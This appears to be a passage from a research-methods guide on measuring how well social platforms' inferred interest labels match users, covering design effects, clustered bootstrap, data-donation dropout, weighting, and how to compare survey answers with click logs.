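Caravaca and colleagues' 45,310 ratings came from only 154 people. Some people rate nearly everything generously, while someone who shares a laptop may reject dozens of labels because they reflect another person's browsing. A person's 200th rating therefore adds less information than the first rating from somebody new.

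The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = number of ratings ÷ design effect

Here m is the average number of ratings per person, and ρ (rho) is the within-person correlation. ρ is 0 if two ratings from one person are no more alike than ratings from two different people, and 1 if each person gives all their labels the same rating.

The average participant gave 45,310 ÷ 154 = 294 ratings. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 293 × 0.1 = 30.3, and the effective sample is 45,310 ÷ 30.3, or about 1,500. For a share p and an effective sample n, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). If participants found 39% of the labels relevant, the margin is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.45 points if every rating were independent.

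| Within-person correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin on 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45,310 | 0.45 points |
| 0.05 | 15.7 | 2,900 | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 30.3 | 1,500 | 2.5 points |
| 0.2 | 59.6 | 760 | 3.5 points |

The 0.1 is an assumption. Caravaca and colleagues found that ratings varied significantly from person to person, but did not publish the correlation. The formula also assumes that everyone gave the same number of ratings. Some people gave far more than others, which makes the true design effect larger.

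More ratings from the same people add little precision. With a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would be 2.9 points if the 154 people had rated only 20 labels each, compared with 2.5 points for all their ratings. The plan's 400 people with 30 ratings each would give a margin of 1.7 points, with about a quarter as many ratings as the 154 people gave.

This problem affects comparisons between platforms less, because a harsh rater marks down both Facebook and LinkedIn. But Caravaca and colleagues compared the platforms' ratings with a standard chi-squared test, which treats each rating as independent and so can make small differences look more certain than they are.

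Researchers who have the data can use a clustered bootstrap instead of guessing the correlation. For the planned test, they would draw 400 participants at random, allowing repeats, keep all the ratings from each person drawn, and recalculate the result. They would repeat this about 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If participants swapped labels in pairs, researchers should draw whole pairs, since the two people's results are linked.

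Park's interval for the news app's recommendations, 0.64 to 4.37 points, came from this method. If every click had been independent, the interval would have been roughly 1.6 to 2.7 points.

### Averaging over labels or over people

If one user has 900 labels, 30% of them right, and another has 100, 80% of them right, pooling the labels gives an accuracy of (270 + 80) ÷ 1,000 = 35%. Averaging the two users' accuracy rates gives 55%.

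The pooled figure applies to a label picked at random, while the per-person figure applies to the average user's profile. A regulator asking how well a platform describes its users should probably prefer the per-person figure. The two figures are likely to differ on Facebook and Twitter, because people who rated more labels also rejected a larger share of them.

Behaviour can be even more uneven. NORC, a US research organisation, found in donated data from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram that 10% of users saw about half of all the gambling content. A pooled test of gambling recommendations would mostly reflect those users.

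### Who is missing

To end up with 400 participants, a researcher has to ask many more people. In the closest precedent, *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked Facebook users in Germany for a record of their logins and the file listing the interests Facebook had inferred for them.

Three other studies involve different data. Mulder (2026), in *From Surveys to Digital Traces*, describes asking members of a randomly sampled Dutch panel for WhatsApp data. *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* (Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues, 2025) covers members of the same panel aged 50 or over, who were asked for activity records from their phones. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* covers German users of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

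| Data requested | Answered the survey | Agreed to donate | Donated | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook interests and logins | 1,092 | 725 | 345 | 32% |
| WhatsApp | 3,598 | 929 | 492 | 14% |
| Phone activity records | 2,086 | 606 | 256 | 12% |
| Any of four platforms | 2,318 | Not given | 297 | 13% |

At these rates, recruiting 400 donors would require about 1,300 to 3,300 completed surveys. The Facebook rate is probably higher than most studies should expect, because those participants had already let researchers install tracking software on at least one device.

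Many people agree to donate their data but then run into trouble. Of 41 people in the Facebook study who explained why they hadn't donated, 83% mentioned a technical problem. People who trusted researchers more were more likely to succeed in donating, as were people who trusted Facebook less. Keusch and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted Facebook may have been curious about what it knew. These sceptics might also judge their labels more harshly, which would make Facebook look worse.

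Explaining the tracking more clearly may also lead fewer people to take part, especially among those who value privacy, as *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) warns. There is some evidence for this in the study of phone activity, where participants who saw an example of the data they would be sharing were 5 percentage points less likely to agree. Showing the example is still worthwhile, because people who agree without seeing it, but would have refused if they had, haven't really consented.

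A desktop extension leaves out people who use only phones. In the Facebook study, 179 survey respondents did not go on to the donation task, which required a computer. Researchers could accept data exports from phone users instead, but would then have no browsing log for them. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that requests for longer periods of Facebook and Instagram data increased dropout, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files. Researchers who need only the interest list should therefore request as little else as possible.

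Even people who install the software may be only partly tracked. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of participants in commercial tracking panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy used a device or browser that the software did not track. The number and type of devices mattered more than personal characteristics. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where Bosch Jover works, recommends encouraging participants to install the software on every device.

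People who have turned personalisation off may have no visible interest list to test, so the researcher should count them and report them separately.

Even among the over-50s in the phone study, donors tended to be younger. The share of people aged 50 to 54 was 11 percentage points higher among donors than in the survey, and the share aged 75 or over was 18 points lower. Donors were also richer, better educated and healthier, and they reported more physical activity, which the study was meant to measure. By contrast, donors in the Facebook study didn't differ from non-donors in how often they said they used Facebook.

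More participants will drop out before the follow-up. In the study of four platforms, 68% of the first donors did not donate again about six months later. Fewer should drop out over four weeks, particularly if they receive much of their payment at the end. Facebook also changed the structure of its export during the study's second round, which made an unknown number of donations unusable. Testers can catch such changes early by requesting their own data every few days.

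About 13% of donors in the first round removed part of their data before sending it, mostly searches, comments and lists of accounts they followed. Nobody removed any TikTok viewing history, perhaps because it contained only dates and links. Interest labels are readable words, so people may be more inclined to hide them. The extension can record how many labels someone hides without recording the labels themselves.

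### What weighting can fix

The researcher can weight the results, as Meta does with its survey answers. For example, 320 of the 400 participants might be under 50 and 80 older, while each group makes up half of the platform's users. If younger participants accept 45% of their labels and older ones 30%, the unweighted acceptance rate is 42%. Weighting each younger person by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each older one by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 lowers the rate to 37.5%.

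The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 80 people:

effective number of people = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size is 400² ÷ (320 × 0.625² + 80 × 2.5²) = 256, so the margin of error is about 25% wider than with 400 equally weighted people.

The 80 older participants may also be unusually confident with computers, which may make their profiles more detailed. Weighting for education and digital skills as well helps only if the researcher knows how levels of each are distributed among the platform's users.

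Weighting cannot make up for a group with no participants. If 30% of users have only a phone and the test includes none of them, a result of 39% applies only to the other 70%. If the figure for phone-only users could be anywhere between 20% and 60%, the figure for everyone lies between 33% and 45%, and recruiting another 4,000 laptop owners would not narrow that range.

Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, summarises a Dutch study by Ernesto de León, who invited about 4,600 people and received data from 500. Donors had more education, better digital skills and more trust in science. The relationships between personal characteristics and online behaviour were often similar among donors and in the full sample, but some changed direction. The difference between how often people accept their own labels and how often they accept someone else's may therefore apply more widely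 than the share of their own labels they accept.

### When answers and clicks disagree

Once the four weeks are over, the researcher can sort every label by both standards. A hypothetical set of 1,000 labels might look like this:

| | Clicked on the subject | Didn't click |
|---|---|---|
| Said they were interested | 250 | 200 |
| Said they weren't | 150 | 400 |

Precision is 45% according to the survey answers and 40% according to the clicks. It is 25% if a label has to pass both tests and 60% if it has to pass at least one. Disagreements between the answers and the clicks can show what went wrong, but each has several possible causes.

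| Result | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks but not answers | The person hides or regrets the interest | Ask whether they read about it last month, then whether they want to see more or less of it |
| | The visits were for work or another person | Ask whom or what they were for |
| | The platform kept showing the subject | Count only visits that began with a search or a typed address |
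| Answers but not clicks | The activity was on another device | Recalculate for people whose devices are all tracked |
| | The interest is seasonal or mostly offline | Ask when they last did something about it, and record for longer |
| | The answer was meant to impress | Ask for a recent example |
| Neither | The interest has faded | Ask whether it was ever true, and see whether the label disappears |
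| | The platform misread an action | Repeat the action on test accounts |
| | The researcher put the label in the wrong category | Have someone else categorise it without seeing the results |

The first follow-up can distinguish people who are ashamed of a habit from people who regret it. If someone denies reading celebrity gossip that appears in their log, they may be hiding it, or they may have forgotten reading it or lent someone their laptop. A person who admits reading it but wants to read less regrets the habit.

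Where a click began also matters. In the news app that Park studied, clicks from category tabs matched people's declared interests better than clicks from headline sections. Users have to choose a tab, while the app shows headlines to everyone. On another measure, however, clicks in the home feed matched best, so the pattern isn't entirely clear.

*Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys* (2024) cautions that digital trace data, such as click logs, aren't always better than survey answers. Most people are only partly tracked, so when someone says they like something but has no recorded click on it, the missing click is weak evidence against the interest.

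A label that neither the survey nor four weeks of clicks supports is the most likely to be wrong, though both can miss a seasonal interest.

### Checking a published accuracy figure

- What is it a percentage of: labels, people, ads or recommendations?
- What made a label correct, and where was the cut-off?
- Who chose the labels that people judged, and how?
- How well would another user's profile, or a list of popular subjects, have done?
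- Did the researchers look for missed interests as well as wrong ones?
- How many people took part, and does the margin of error allow for repeated ratings from each?
- How many people did the researchers ask, and who refused, dropped out or couldn't take part?
- Did the researchers choose the main result and the exclusions before seeing the data?
- When did they collect the profiles, and has the platform changed its labels or targeting since?
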